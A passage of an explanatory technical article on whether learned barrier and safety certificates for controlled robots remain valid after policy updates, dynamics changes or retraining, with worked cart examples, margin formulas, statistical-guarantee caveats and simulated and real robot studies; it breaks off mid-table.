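# Whether learned safety certificates remain valid after a model is updated or fine-tuned

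## What does a learned safety certificate guarantee?

A learned safety certificate is a function, usually a neural network, that serves as a proof that a controlled system such as a car or a drone never enters a dangerous state. The function assigns a number to every state. If these numbers satisfy a few inequalities, the system is safe for all future time, and this can be established without simulating it. The idea comes from control theory, where Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at a resting point, date from the late nineteenth century. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced barrier certificates, which prove safety, in 2004. Finding such a function used to take luck and manual work unless the system had polynomial equations. Since about 2018, researchers have instead fitted neural networks to the inequalities, often training the controller along with the certificate.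 *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) surveys this work.

A learned safety certificate's proof applies to a system with one controller, one set of physical dynamics and one definition of danger. Engineers retrain controllers, loads and surfaces change, and new obstacles appear, so a certificate that was valid last month may prove nothing about the machine today. Language models raise a related problem because developers keep training them after attaching safety monitors, although most of those monitors are classifiers without a proof.

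### The barrier conditions

A car example from *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the basic terms. The car drives at constant speed and has to follow a straight line. Its *state* is its distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. The *action* is the rate at which the car steers. The *policy*, or controller, picks an action in each state; here it is a neural network with five hidden neurons. The *dynamics* determine the next state from the current state and action. The *unsafe set* contains every state in which the car is more than 5 units from the line or points more than 90 degrees away from it. The car starts within 1 unit of the line and within about 11 degrees of its direction, and it is safe if no trajectory from any such start ever reaches the unsafe set. A barrier function covers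 the trajectories from all of these starts, whereas Zhao and colleagues' simulations from 50 random starting states tested only 50 trajectories.

For systems that move in discrete steps, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, give the conditions in a convenient form. Write x for the state, π(x) for the action that the policy picks there, and f(x, u) for the state that follows x under action u. A function B is a barrier certificate if, for some constant λ between 0 and 1, it satisfies

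- the start condition: B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state x;
- the separation condition: B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state x;
- the step condition: B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λB(x) for every state x outside the unsafe set.

Safety follows by induction. At the start, B ≤ 0. If B(x) ≤ 0 at a state x, then x is not unsafe (by separation), so the step condition applies and the next value of B is at most λB(x), which is also at most 0. B therefore never rises above 0, and the trajectory never reaches an unsafe state.

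The states with B(x) ≤ 0 therefore form a *safe set*, one that the system never leaves once it is inside. The constant λ controls how quickly the system may approach the edge of that set. With λ = 1, the version that Anand and Zamani (2023), in *Formally Verified Neural Network Control Barrier Certificates for Unknown Systems*, use, B may never increase. With λ = 0.5, a state at B = −1 may move to −0.5 and then to −0.25, always closer to 0 but never past it. (Lv and colleagues describe their step condition as a ban on any increase of B, which for negative values is true only when λ = 1.)

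Many papers reverse the sign, so that B is positive on the safe set. Papers on continuous-time systems replace the step condition with a condition on B's rate of change. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, require B to be decreasing wherever it equals 0. The logic is the same in each case. The conditions all involve the policy, the dynamics and the unsafe set, so a change to any of these can invalidate the proof.

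### An example to check by hand

A simple example is a cart whose state is a single number x, its sideways position. Its dynamics are next x = x + 0.1u, and its policy, u = −2x, pushes it back towards the middle, so next x = 0.8x. The cart starts with |x| ≤ 0.5, and positions with |x| > 1 are unsafe. A candidate certificate is B(x) = x² − 0.5, with λ = 0.64.

On the starting states, x² is at most 0.25, so B is at most −0.25 and the start condition holds. On the unsafe states, x² exceeds 1, so B exceeds 0.5 and the separation condition holds. For the step condition, the value of B after one step is (0.8x)² − 0.5 = 0.64x² − 0.5, which is 0.18 less than λB(x) = 0.64x² − 0.32 for every x. This difference is the *margin* of the step condition, the amount of slack beyond what the proof requires.

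The certified set here is |x| ≤ √0.5, or about 0.707. It contains all the starting states, as it must, but it is smaller than it could be. A cart at x = 0.9 is also safe, since every step brings it nearer to the middle, but this B does not prove it. A state outside the certified set lacks a proof of safety but may still be safe. Control engineers call forbidding such states anyway *conservatism*.

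### Fitting a neural network to the conditions

A parabola works for the cart, but nobody can guess the formula for a machine with six or twelve state variables, so a neural network is trained to represent B instead. The method that Dawson and colleagues describe turns each inequality into a penalty. The designer samples many states and, at each one, penalizes the network by the amount it violates the condition that applies there: max(B(x), 0) on starting states, max(−B(x), 0) on unsafe ones, and max(B(next x) − λB(x), 0) for the step condition. The loss is the average of these penalties, and gradient descent adjusts the weights of B to reduce it. If the policy is also a neural network, the same loss can train both. The inequalities supply the training signal, so no human has to label the states.

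A loss of zero usually means that no sampled state violates a condition. However, *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) averages over the samples before applying the penalty, so a state that satisfies a condition by a wide margin can cancel out one that violates it. Even if every sampled state passes, the states between the samples remain untested, and the two-line proof requires the step condition to hold at every state the system may visit. Dawson and colleagues therefore treat zero loss only as statistical evidence that a certificate is valid.

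Passing a check on sampled states can be weak evidence that a certificate holds everywhere. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the probability that N independent uniform samples miss every violating state as (1 − ε)^N, where ε is the fraction of the space those states fill. Dawson and colleagues fit a barrier function for a satellite with six state variables on 100,000 sampled states. A box one tenth as wide as the state space in each of six dimensions fills one millionth of it, so 100,000 uniform samples would miss a violating region of that size about nine times in ten.

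More sampling helps only slowly, so practitioners search for violations. In *counterexample-guided* training, a learner fits the network and a verifier searches for a state that breaks a condition. Any such state is added to the training data and the learner fits the network again, until the verifier can show that no violation exists. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, presents this as a typical framework because random sampling does not suffice. When a check fails, Zhao and colleagues instead require larger margins in the loss. They first trained their car's networks with no margin on the rate at which B falls, and the networks passed formal verification once the required margin was 0.01. Training took about 26 seconds on a laptop, and verification took 8.

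Training on single counterexamples can work poorly, because each one corrects the network at one point and may leave nearby points wrong. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) trains on whole regions of violating states instead, and obtains certificates on complex tasks where training on single points fails. Another method trains the network directly on the bounds that a verifier computes, which makes it much easier to verify afterwards. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), a language model proposes formulas as candidates, and a solver or the proof checker Lean tests them. The guarantee depends entirely on the check, however the candidate was produced.

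### From sampled states to all states

A check is *sound* if it never passes a function that violates the conditions. Exhaustive verification and a grid of samples with a Lipschitz bound are the two established ways to obtain a sound check. A statistical bound takes less computation, but it is not sound and instead has a stated probability of error.

Exhaustive verification covers the state space with regions and checks each region as a whole. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, divide the space into simplices (triangles, in two dimensions). On each simplex they compute linear upper and lower bounds on the network, its gradient and the dynamics. Linear functions on a simplex take their extreme values at the corners, so checking the corners is enough to check every state inside. If the pessimistic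 bound satisfies the certificate's conditions, the simplex passes. If even the optimistic bound violates them, the simplex contains a counterexample and the certificate is invalid. Otherwise, the program splits the simplex along its longest edge and checks each half.

This kind of verification was for years the field's bottleneck. In 2022 Dawson and colleagues knew of no effective method for networks of more than about 100 neurons, and one approach in their survey had reached only 16. Vertovec and colleagues fully verified a network with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons in 145 seconds on an old consumer graphics card, while the general-purpose solver dReal ran out of time. On a smaller network their method took 1.7 seconds and dReal took 635. Difficulty does not depend only on size, since their hardest case was a network of just two 64-neuron layers, which needed three million regions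 and 36 minutes. A check based on loose bounds can also fail to confirm a valid certificate. For networks built from ReLU units, which are linear on each of many flat-sided pieces, *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition that holds exactly when the system cannot leave the safe set, so a certificate that fails this condition is invalid.

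The grid method relies on a limit to how fast a function can change. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its values at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between them. In the cart example, B(x) = x² − 0.5 has Lipschitz constant 1 on the starting states. Its highest value at the five points −0.4, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 is −0.34. Every starting state lies within 0.1 of one of these points, so B is at most −0.34 + 0.1 = −0.24 on all of the infinitely many starting states, which proves the start condition.

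Anand and Zamani build this reasoning into training. They require that the worst sampled value, plus the Lipschitz constant times the grid spacing, be at most 0. Their method needs only samples of the system's behaviour and a bound on how abruptly that behaviour can change, not the equations of motion, but the proof depends on the bound being correct. A grid check also requires the step condition to hold with some margin, which choosing λ = 1 can remove. For the cart, the step condition with λ = 1 reduces to −0.36x² ≤ 0. At x = 0, where the cart rests, the two sides are equal, so the margin is zero and no grid is fine enough. With λ = 0.64, the margin is 0.18 everywhere. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) deliberately uses the same kind of margin by certifying a looser step condition than the one used in training, which permits sparser samples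 deep inside the safe set.

Grid checks become impractical as the number of state variables grows. Five points per axis make five points for the cart, which has one state variable, but 244 million for a machine with twelve. Using too few points can invalidate the proof. Jin and colleagues checked each set of states for a cart with a balancing pole, which has four state variables, on 500 points with a margin of 0.0001. Spread evenly over the whole state space, that is fewer than five points per axis. Their barrier function has to change sign within the distance of 0.1 that separates starting states from unsafe ones, so it varies by more than the margin allows between neighbouring grid points, and their check looks more like a test than a proof.

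Statistical bounds avoid the dimension problem by giving a weaker guarantee. If 13,809 fresh random states, none of them used in training, all satisfy the conditions, then one can conclude with 99.9999% confidence that at most one state in a thousand violates them. The required number of samples is the same for two state variables or two hundred. If the samples were also used to fit the certificate, the number also depends on how many variables the designer optimised, as the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains. The survey also notes that the guarantee contains two nested probabilities, the confidence in the bound and the rate of violations that the bound permits. The second means that the conditions hold for most states but not necessarily all. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) implements both a sound and a statistical method, and the statistical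 one scales better but allows a set of states that violate the conditions.

A robot that makes fifty decisions a second passes through a thousand states in twenty seconds, so it may soon reach a violating state even if only one state in a thousand violates the certificate's condition. Its motion may also steer it towards the region where the condition fails. It is therefore more useful to bound the risk per trajectory. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) guarantees, with confidence 1 − β, that a new trajectory violates the certificate with probability at most ε. This bound covers only trajectories from the same source as the training data, and changing the robot's policy changes that source.

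Dawson and colleagues note that an unverified certificate can still guide the training of a policy, and that engineers can deploy it with a monitor that checks its conditions as the system runs.

### Related certificates

A *Lyapunov function* is zero at a goal state, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory, like energy in a system with friction. It proves that the system settles at the goal, but does not by itself prove that the system stays safe on the way. When Jin and colleagues trained a cart-and-pole policy with only a Lyapunov-like function, all five simulated trajectories headed for the goal, but four of them crossed the unsafe set. Adding a barrier function to the training removed the crossings.

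*Reachability analysis* works backwards from the unsafe set to compute all states from which the worst possible disturbance can force the system into that set despite the best possible control (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*). It also produces a controller that keeps the system safe from every other starting state. However, on a conventional grid, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

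For systems with random disturbances, a *probabilistic barrier* requires only that the expected next value of B be no higher than its current value. If B is never negative and is at least 1 on unsafe states, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B's starting value. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) studies learned certificates of this kind and warns that the expected-value condition may not hold across the whole state space even when it appears to hold on the training data.

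### Control barrier functions and action filters

A barrier certificate is specific to one policy because π appears in the step condition. A *control barrier function* does not depend on a policy. It must satisfy the start and separation conditions, but in place of the step condition it requires only that every state x in the safe set have some available action u with B(f(x, u)) ≤ λB(x). Actions that satisfy this inequality are admissible. At each step, an *action filter* checks the action the policy proposes and, if it is inadmissible, replaces it with the nearest admissible one. For the many machines whose motion depends linearly on the action, Dawson and colleagues show that finding this replacement is a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that a robot can solve many times a second.

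In the cart example, a filter built from B and λ keeps the cart safe even if the original policy is replaced by a bad one that proposes u = +2 in every state. Without the filter, the bad policy drives the cart from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.1, which is unsafe. The filter admits an action only if (x + 0.1u)² ≤ 0.64x² + 0.18. At x = 0, this allows any action between −4.24 and +4.24, so the filter leaves the proposal unchanged. At x = 0.7, the largest admissible action is about +0.026, so the filter reduces the proposal to that value. The cart slowly approaches 0.707 but never passes it.

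The filter needs at least one admissible action to exist. The cart always has one in its safe set, because doing nothing is admissible there. A car at speed can't rely on doing nothing, and if its brakes are too weak for the barrier function in use, the filter's problem has no solution when the car most needs one. Vertovec and colleagues therefore include motor limits in the condition they verify. Safety can also conflict with the task. Dawson and colleagues describe deadlocks, in which the robot stops because no safe action brings it closer to its goal.

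Within these limits, the guarantee holds for any policy behind the filter, including one that is unverified or still learning. It does depend on the dynamics, which the filter uses to predict the next state, and on the unsafe set for which B was verified.

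## Which changes to a system invalidate its certificate?

Each barrier condition involves only some parts of the system, so most changes can invalidate only one condition. The table shows which conditions to recheck after each kind of change.

| Change | Start condition | Separation condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| New starting states | check again | still holds | still holds |
| New unsafe region | still holds | check again | still holds |
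| Updated policy | still holds | still holds | check again |
| Changed dynamics | still holds | still holds | check again |
| Retrained certificate | check again | check again | check again |

The start condition depends on B and the set of starting states. For the cart, where B(x) = x² − 0.5, the condition still holds if an operator widens the starting range from 0.5 to 0.7, because B(0.7) = −0.01, but it fails at 0.8, where B(0.8) = 0.14.

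The separation condition depends on B and the unsafe set. If someone leaves a crate between positions 0.8 and 0.9, the certificate still holds because B is at least 0.14 there. A crate between 0.6 and 0.65 invalidates the certificate because B(0.6) = −0.14, even though the cart, its policy and B haven't changed. Lv and colleagues point out that a policy may drive into a new obstacle it wasn't trained with, and that the old certificate may no longer rule out this collision. These two problems need not occur together. The cart starts within 0.5 of the middle and always moves inward, so it never reaches the second crate, even though that crate invalidates the certificate.

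The step condition depends on the policy and the dynamics as well as on B. Retraining a policy changes its actions, while a heavier load or a slippery floor changes what those actions do. For machines whose motion depends linearly on the action, Dawson and colleagues show that a gap between the model and the real machine adds two unknown terms to the condition. One is independent of the action and the other is proportional to it, so larger actions can increase the error. Some changes are harmless. If a slippery floor halves the effect of the cart's steering, the next position is 0.9x instead of 0.8x, and the step condition still holds at every position up to 1, though its smallest margin falls from 0.18 to 0.01.

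Retraining the certificate can break any of the three conditions, because B appears in each. Suppose retraining changes the cart's B by at most ε at every position. The start and separation conditions have margins of 0.25 and 0.5. The step condition contains B twice, once multiplied by λ = 0.64, so it still holds if 1.64ε ≤ 0.18. This is the tightest limit, so the new B is valid if ε is at most about 0.11. A larger change may also be harmless, but confirming that requires running the verifier again.

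A proof can also stop applying because the system leaves the region the verifier covered. Cheng and Yan's *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* describes this for the networks that interpret camera images in self-driving cars, which engineers keep improving. An earlier verification result can stop applying because the network is fine-tuned or because newly encountered examples enlarge the set of inputs it has to handle.

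### How large a change a certificate tolerates

A certificate with a positive margin survives small changes to the policy, and the margin determines how small they must be. Suppose that the step condition holds with margin m, so that B(f(x, π(x))) ≤ λB(x) − m at every state x outside the unsafe set. An update replaces π with a policy π′ whose action differs from the old one by at most d in every state. Let L_f be the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics with respect to the action, and L_B the Lipschitz constant of B. Then

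- the next state moves by at most L_f·d;
- the value of B at the next state changes by at most L_B·L_f·d;
- therefore B(f(x, π′(x))) ≤ λB(x) − m + L_B·L_f·d.

The step condition still holds as long as L_B·L_f·d is no larger than m. An update is therefore harmless if

d ≤ m / (L_B·L_f).

For the cart, m = 0.18 and L_f = 0.1. Between positions −1 and 1, the slope of x² − 0.5 is at most 2, so L_B = 2. The formula gives 0.18 / (2 × 0.1) = 0.9, so the certificate stays valid for any new policy whose steering differs from the old policy's by at most 0.9 at every position.

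The limit applies in every state, and fine-tuning that barely changes a network's actions on the test data may still change them a great deal in some rare state. The limit also applies to the total change since the last verification. Ten updates of 0.2 each may add up to a change of 2, even though each update alone is well within the limit of 0.9. Translating a limit on actions into a region of permitted network weights takes a further calculation.

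The same reasoning covers changed dynamics. If the next state shifts by at most r, the certificate remains valid as long as L_B·r ≤ m, which for the cart means a shift of at most 0.09 per step. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument in reverse. It starts from the model error r that the controller must withstand, then requires a margin of L_B·r at every step. (CBF stands for control barrier function and CLF for control Lyapunov function.) Policy changes and dynamics changes use up the same margin. If an update changes the cart's steering by 0.5, it may take up 0.1 of the 0.18, leaving room for the dynamics to shift the next state by only 0.04 per step.

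The tolerance depends on the certificate as well as the system. With λ = 1, the cart's B has no margin at x = 0, so any steering error there violates the step condition.

### An invalid certificate and an unsafe system

The formula is cautious because it assumes the steepest slope of B everywhere. For the cart, we can compute the exact tolerance. If the new policy adds an error e to the old action, the next position is 0.8x + 0.1e, and the step condition reduces to 0.16xe + 0.01e² ≤ 0.18. For positive e, this condition is hardest to satisfy at x = 1, where it holds up to e ≈ 1.05.

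The system tolerates larger errors than the certificate covers. Under a constant error e, the cart drifts towards position e/2, so it stays safe for errors up to 2. The table shows a cart that starts at 0.5.

| Constant steering error | Step condition | Where the cart ends up | Leaves the certified set (0.707)? | Becomes unsafe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | holds everywhere | 0.45 | no | no |
| 1.2 | fails beyond 0.86 | 0.6 | no | no |
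| 1.5 | fails beyond 0.66 | 0.75 | yes | no |
| 2.5 | fails beyond 0.29 | heads for 1.25 | yes | yes, at the fifth step |

Only the error of 2.5 causes an accident. With an error of 1.2, the certificate fails its check only at positions that the cart never reaches. The safety proof uses the step condition only where B ≤ 0, so a verifier that checked just those positions would pass this certificate for errors up to about 1.41. With an error of 1.5, the cart leaves the certified set, so this B can't prove it safe. But the cart settles at 0.75, well short of the limit, and a certificate with a slightly larger safe set would prove it safe.

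If a certificate fails its check after an update, the system may therefore still be safe, but the engineer no longer has a proof that it is. A month without accidents does not restore the proof, because the system may not yet have reached a state in which it fails.

### Updating a policy behind an action filter

A policy behind an action filter can be updated without a new proof if the system starts in a certified state and its operating conditions stay within the filter's assumptions. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) specifies both requirements. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), the policy is also trained behind the filter, so the learning algorithm can optimise for the task alone.

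The filter does not protect against changed dynamics in this way, and it can leave the system more exposed to them. Suppose a crosswind pushes the cart 0.1 to the right at every step. Under the original policy, u = −2x, the cart still settles safely at 0.5. The bad policy from the earlier example, which always proposes u = +2, was safe behind the filter in still air, but in the wind the filtered cart approaches about 1.02, which is unsafe. The filter admits even actions that only just satisfy the step condition, so a bad policy can use up the whole margin and leave none for the wind. A filter designed to withstand wind has to reserve part of the margin for it, as in the robust condition of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues.

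The guarantee for every policy also requires the filter to be correct at every state in the safe set. A verifier can establish this, but many learned filters have only passed tests on states that an earlier policy visited. The cart never goes beyond 0.5 under its original policy, but under the bad policy it moves to just below 0.707 and the filter holds it there. If the engineers had tested the filter only on the original policy's trajectories, the cart would spend nearly all its time under the bad policy at positions they had never tested.

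Several recent papers on learned filters describe this problem. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) studies filters for robots that work from camera images. These filters are trained on the cautious behaviour of a safety policy but then applied to a task policy that visits different states, so their estimates are poor where accuracy matters most. *Learning Conservative Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data* (2025) adds that the filter itself shifts the visited states, because it changes the actions. A common solution is to alternate between running the filter and retraining it until the training states match those visited in use. Standard statistical bounds then apply, but a later policy update can make the two sets of states differ again.

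*FAITH* (2026) trains the filter alongside a changing task policy, and keeps old records of unsafe and nearly unsafe situations so that the filter does not lose what it learned from them. This should help in practice, but the learned filter only approximates the ideal one, so the paper's safety result does not extend to the deployed controller. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) has the robot stop when the filter can no longer keep its uncertainty below a threshold. Stopping is reasonable for an arm that pulls blocks from a Jenga tower, but less so for an aircraft.

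### Why statistical guarantees lapse

Statistical guarantees stop applying after a policy update because the robot's new runs no longer come from the same source as the tested ones. In conformal prediction, a common method for obtaining such guarantees, an engineer might run the robot 200 times under one policy and record the motion-prediction model's largest error in each run. The 181st smallest error is then a 90% bound, meaning that the largest error in a new run stays below it with probability at least 90%. The bound holds because the new run's error is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. This requires the new run to be *exchangeable* with the old ones, as it is if the same policy produced them all under the same conditions.

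An engineer would naturally build the 90% bound into the controller as a safety margin, but doing so changes the policy and breaks this requirement. The robot then visits different states, where the model's errors may be larger. If the engineer computes a new bound from new runs and builds that in, the policy changes again.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct an example in which this takes the probability of staying safe from 1 to 0. The state starts between 0 and 1, and negative values are unsafe. The original policy always pushes the state upwards, so every run is safe. However, the model has the direction of steering backwards, which makes its measured errors large. Given a large error bound, the new controller steers hard in the direction that the model predicts is safe, which actually drives the state below 0 in every run. The error bound was supposed to hold in 90% of runs, but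 it holds in none. The example is a worst case, since an engineer would probably notice a model that confuses left and right, but it shows that without further assumptions, an error bound calibrated under one policy is not guaranteed to hold under the next.

In their maze simulation, a less extreme case, a robot has to pass 17 round obstacles using a model that is inaccurate near them. A bound calibrated once, under the first policy, covered only 66.8% of later runs instead of the intended 90%. Recalibrating after each update, but without allowing for the effect of the next one, raised coverage to 87.2%. The robot stayed safe in every run under both methods even though the guarantee had lapsed, as with the cart at an error of 1.5.

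A new policy can also change how its surroundings behave. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car near a pedestrian who moves away from it. The car's predictor ignored this reaction. As the car's plans changed, the coverage of bounds calibrated on data from the first policy fell from the intended 90% to nearly zero. In a second simulation, a drone flew among five others without collisions under every method, including those with outdated bounds. The other drones had all been trained to avoid collisions, so they behaved much the same whatever the first drone's policy was. How much an update damages a statistical guarantee therefore depends on how strongly the surroundings respond to it.

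Both papers restore the guarantee with an allowance similar to the margin formula. They bound how much the policy change can increase the error over a whole run and add that amount to the calibrated bound. Small differences in action can compound from step to step, so the allowance in the 2026 paper grows exponentially with the length of the run, whereas the margin formula covers one step at a time. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reviews other remedies, some with weaker guarantees. One bounds only the long-run average error rate, and another comes with a proof that repeated recalibration converges but no guarantee of coverage after each update.

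### Reusing the same test data

Engineers can weaken a statistical guarantee by using the same test data to choose a series of updates, even if the robot's surroundings stay the same. In the earlier test on 13,809 random states, a policy that violates the step condition too often has at most a one-in-a-million chance of passing. If engineers fix 1,000 candidate policies in advance and test them all on the same states, the chance that any bad one passes rises to at most one in a thousand. But if they adjust a policy until it passes on those states, passing proves very little, because the policy may have been fitted to those states and still violate the condition between them.

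*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of reuse misleads. A language model repeatedly proposed changes to a program that classifies forest types, and the system accepted the change that scored best on a fixed set of 2,000 examples. Over 30 runs of 200 rounds each, it accepted about 390 changes, of which 75 brought no improvement on fresh data. With a test set five times as large, there were still 71 false acceptances. The experiment concerned accuracy, not safety, but an engineer who keeps adjusting a controller against the same calibration runs makes the same mistake.

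Sun and colleagues distinguish three causes of error. Choosing the best of several candidates favours those that scored well by chance, and repeated testing creates more opportunities for error. Standard corrections handle both. The third cause is that later candidates depend on earlier results from the same data, which breaks the assumption behind those corrections. To address this, Sun and colleagues reveal only whether a change was accepted, never its score, and divide the permitted error among all possible sequences of accept-or-reject decisions.

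The error probability allowed for each comparison then falls quickly. With a total error allowance of 5% and eight candidates per round, it is about 0.16% in the first round. By round 100, after three accepted changes, it is less than one in a quadrillion. But the smallest improvement the test can reliably detect only slightly more than doubles over the same period. The method accepted no false improvements in any run, and its final accuracy was close to that of the best alternatives.

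Developers can instead collect new data for every update, which is simpler but requires more sampling. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires them to freeze each candidate before they collect the sample that will test it. The candidate then can't have adapted to its own test, although the total permitted error must still cover all the candidates. For the test on random states, this means at least 13,809 new samples per update. These are easy to collect in a simulator, but on a physical robot each sample takes time and may put the machine at risk.

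## What has happened on robots whose safety guarantees went out of date?

There appears to be no documented robot accident in which a policy update voided a formal certificate. This is weak evidence of safety, because few robots in everyday use have one. In the failures that researchers and regulators have documented, the surroundings changed, the guarantee was wrong from the start, or an update impaired a machine that never had a certificate.

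### A drone in an unexpected wind

In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) deliberately made a guarantee go out of date on a real quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. They had it learn to follow a moving target height indoors, and during one flight they switched on a fan that their model did not include.

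The model treats the quadrotor as a point mass that moves only up and down, so the state is its altitude and vertical velocity. Its acceleration depends on thrust, gravity and an unknown *disturbance* d that covers everything the model leaves out. The designers assume a range for d, which was −2 to 2 m/s² in the fan experiment. For each state, a reachability computation finds V, the vehicle's smallest future clearance from the floor or the 2.8-metre ceiling under the best possible thrust and the worst disturbance in the range. The states with V ≥ 0 form the safe set. V works like a control barrier function with the sign reversed, although Fisac and colleagues computed it on a grid instead of training a network.

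While V is positive, the learning controller flies the vehicle. When V reaches 0, a safety controller overrides it with the thrust that raises V fastest under the worst disturbance. In the first flight, which assumed disturbances within ±1.5 m/s², the learning controller's weights all started at zero and changed throughout. The quadrotor fell at first, and the override applied full thrust and left it hovering just above the floor. After about 40 seconds the learning controller could climb, and by 60 seconds it roughly followed the target. The vehicle never crashed. The override slowed the learning, because data collected during an override do not show what the learning controller's own commands would have done.

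Like the cart's action filter, the override works for any policy, but only if the disturbance stays within the assumed range. Suppose full thrust slows a descent by 5 m/s² in still air, and the safe set allows for a disturbance of up to 2 m/s². That leaves 3 m/s² for braking, so a vehicle sinking at 1 m/s needs 1²/(2 × 3), or about 0.17 metres, to stop. The override starts only at that height. If wind takes away 4 m/s², stopping takes 0.5 metres, and the vehicle hits the floor at about 0.8 m/s despite full thrust.

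Fisac and colleagues therefore added a check on the assumed range. After each measurement, the program estimates d at that state by subtracting the predicted acceleration from the measured one. It then uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates a function between measured points along with its uncertainty, to turn these estimates into a probability distribution for d at the current state. If the probability that d lies in the assumed range falls below a threshold, the safety controller takes over, even when the robot is well inside the safe set. For example, suppose the assumed range is −2 to 2, and the distribution is centred on 0 with 95% of its probability in that range. If new measurements move the centre to 1.5 and leave the spread unchanged, only about 69% remains in the range, so with a threshold of 80% the safety controller would take over.

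The fan experiment used a lighter quadrotor, which was more sensitive to wind, following a slow wave up and down. The fan stood on the floor and pointed sideways and slightly upward, so its effect was strongest near the ground. When it came on at about 45 seconds, the quadrotor's stabiliser had to work harder to keep it level, which disturbed its vertical motion. The program did not recompute the safe set during the flight, so the guarantee was still based on the old conditions. Without the check, the quadrotor struck the ground repeatedly, and did so again when the target next dipped into the wind. With the check, the override started soon after the quadrotor met the airflow near the floor, and the quadrotor stayed out of the affected region for the rest of the flight.

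A theorem in the paper helps explain why retreating worked. The assumed range only has to be correct along one contour of V between 0 and the vehicle's current value, because the safety controller can keep the vehicle from crossing that contour. The wind weakened with height, so the range may well have remained correct along contours farther from the floor. But checking a whole contour takes a lot of computation, so the program checked only the vehicle's current state. The paper describes this local check as a useful heuristic that does not ensure safety globally.

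The method also works only if the safety controller's action is still correct after the change. Full thrust still lifts a quadrotor in wind, but in the backwards-steering example by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, the supposedly safe action causes the accident, so detecting the error would not be enough. The fan experiment compares one flight with the check to one without it, on a system with two state variables. It shows that an outdated guarantee can cause a crash, but not how often the check would prevent one.

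### Guarantees that were wrong from the start

A new guarantee can be worse than the one it replaces. In another of their flights, Fisac and colleagues began with a cautious disturbance range of ±1.5 m/s² and let the program estimate a better one from flight data. After collecting 10 seconds of data, the program took about 2 seconds to compute a new safe set. This set was too large because the program had too little data to estimate the disturbance well. The measured disturbances soon approached the edge of the new range, and the check triggered the override several times, which kept the vehicle away from the ground. A third set, based on 20 seconds of data, was between the first two in size and led to no more overrides of this kind.

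Learned barrier functions trained on idealised models have also failed slightly on real robots. In *ORN-CBF* (2025), a ground robot drove among randomly placed obstacles using a barrier function trained only on synthetic data. The barrier value, which is positive on the safe set in that paper, occasionally fell just below zero because of measurement noise and differences between the model and the robot. A small buffer zone prevented collisions.

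*VertexCBF* (2026) tested a mobile robot with one or two pedestrians deliberately walking into its path. The robot avoided a collision in all ten trials, again with small violations of the barrier condition. The filter always had an admissible action, so the violations came from the model, which assumed ideal wheels, whereas the real robot's tyres slip and its perception is noisy and delayed. *VertexCBF* had allowed for such differences by making the robot and the pedestrians a few centimetres larger in training than they really are.

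Neither certificate had ever matched its robot exactly, so neither went out of date. The extra centimetres allow for a mismatch of roughly known size, but worn tyres or a wet floor could cause a larger one. Ten trials without a collision are also limited evidence, because they are compatible with a collision rate as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

### Retraining after damage, in simulation

Engineers often retrain a policy when its surroundings change, so a later failure could come from either change or both. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studied this combination only in simulation, using policies that learned by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" had to run fast without exceeding a speed limit, while the experimenters removed and restored legs every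 million time steps. A robot arm had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, then repeat all three.

They compared eight methods. The baseline, PPO, is a standard algorithm that optimises only reward. Three methods also limit safety violations, and two others are designed to preserve old skills. One of those two, *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC), penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. The last two methods combine EWC with a way to account for safety. In the table, violations are time steps above the speed limit for the cheetah and accumulated degrees of tilt for the mug. Forgetting is the loss in performance when a task returns, as a fraction of the policy's gain from learning it.

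| Method | Cheetah: violations | Cheetah: forgetting | Arm: violations | Arm: forgetting | Arm: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (reward only) | 7,368 | 0.24 | 112,210 | 0.44 | 89% |
| PPO with EWC (preserves skills) | 6,423 | 0.24 | 130,253 | 0.37 | 88% |
| CPO (limits violations) | 496 | 0.59 | 68,818 | 0.56 | 85% |
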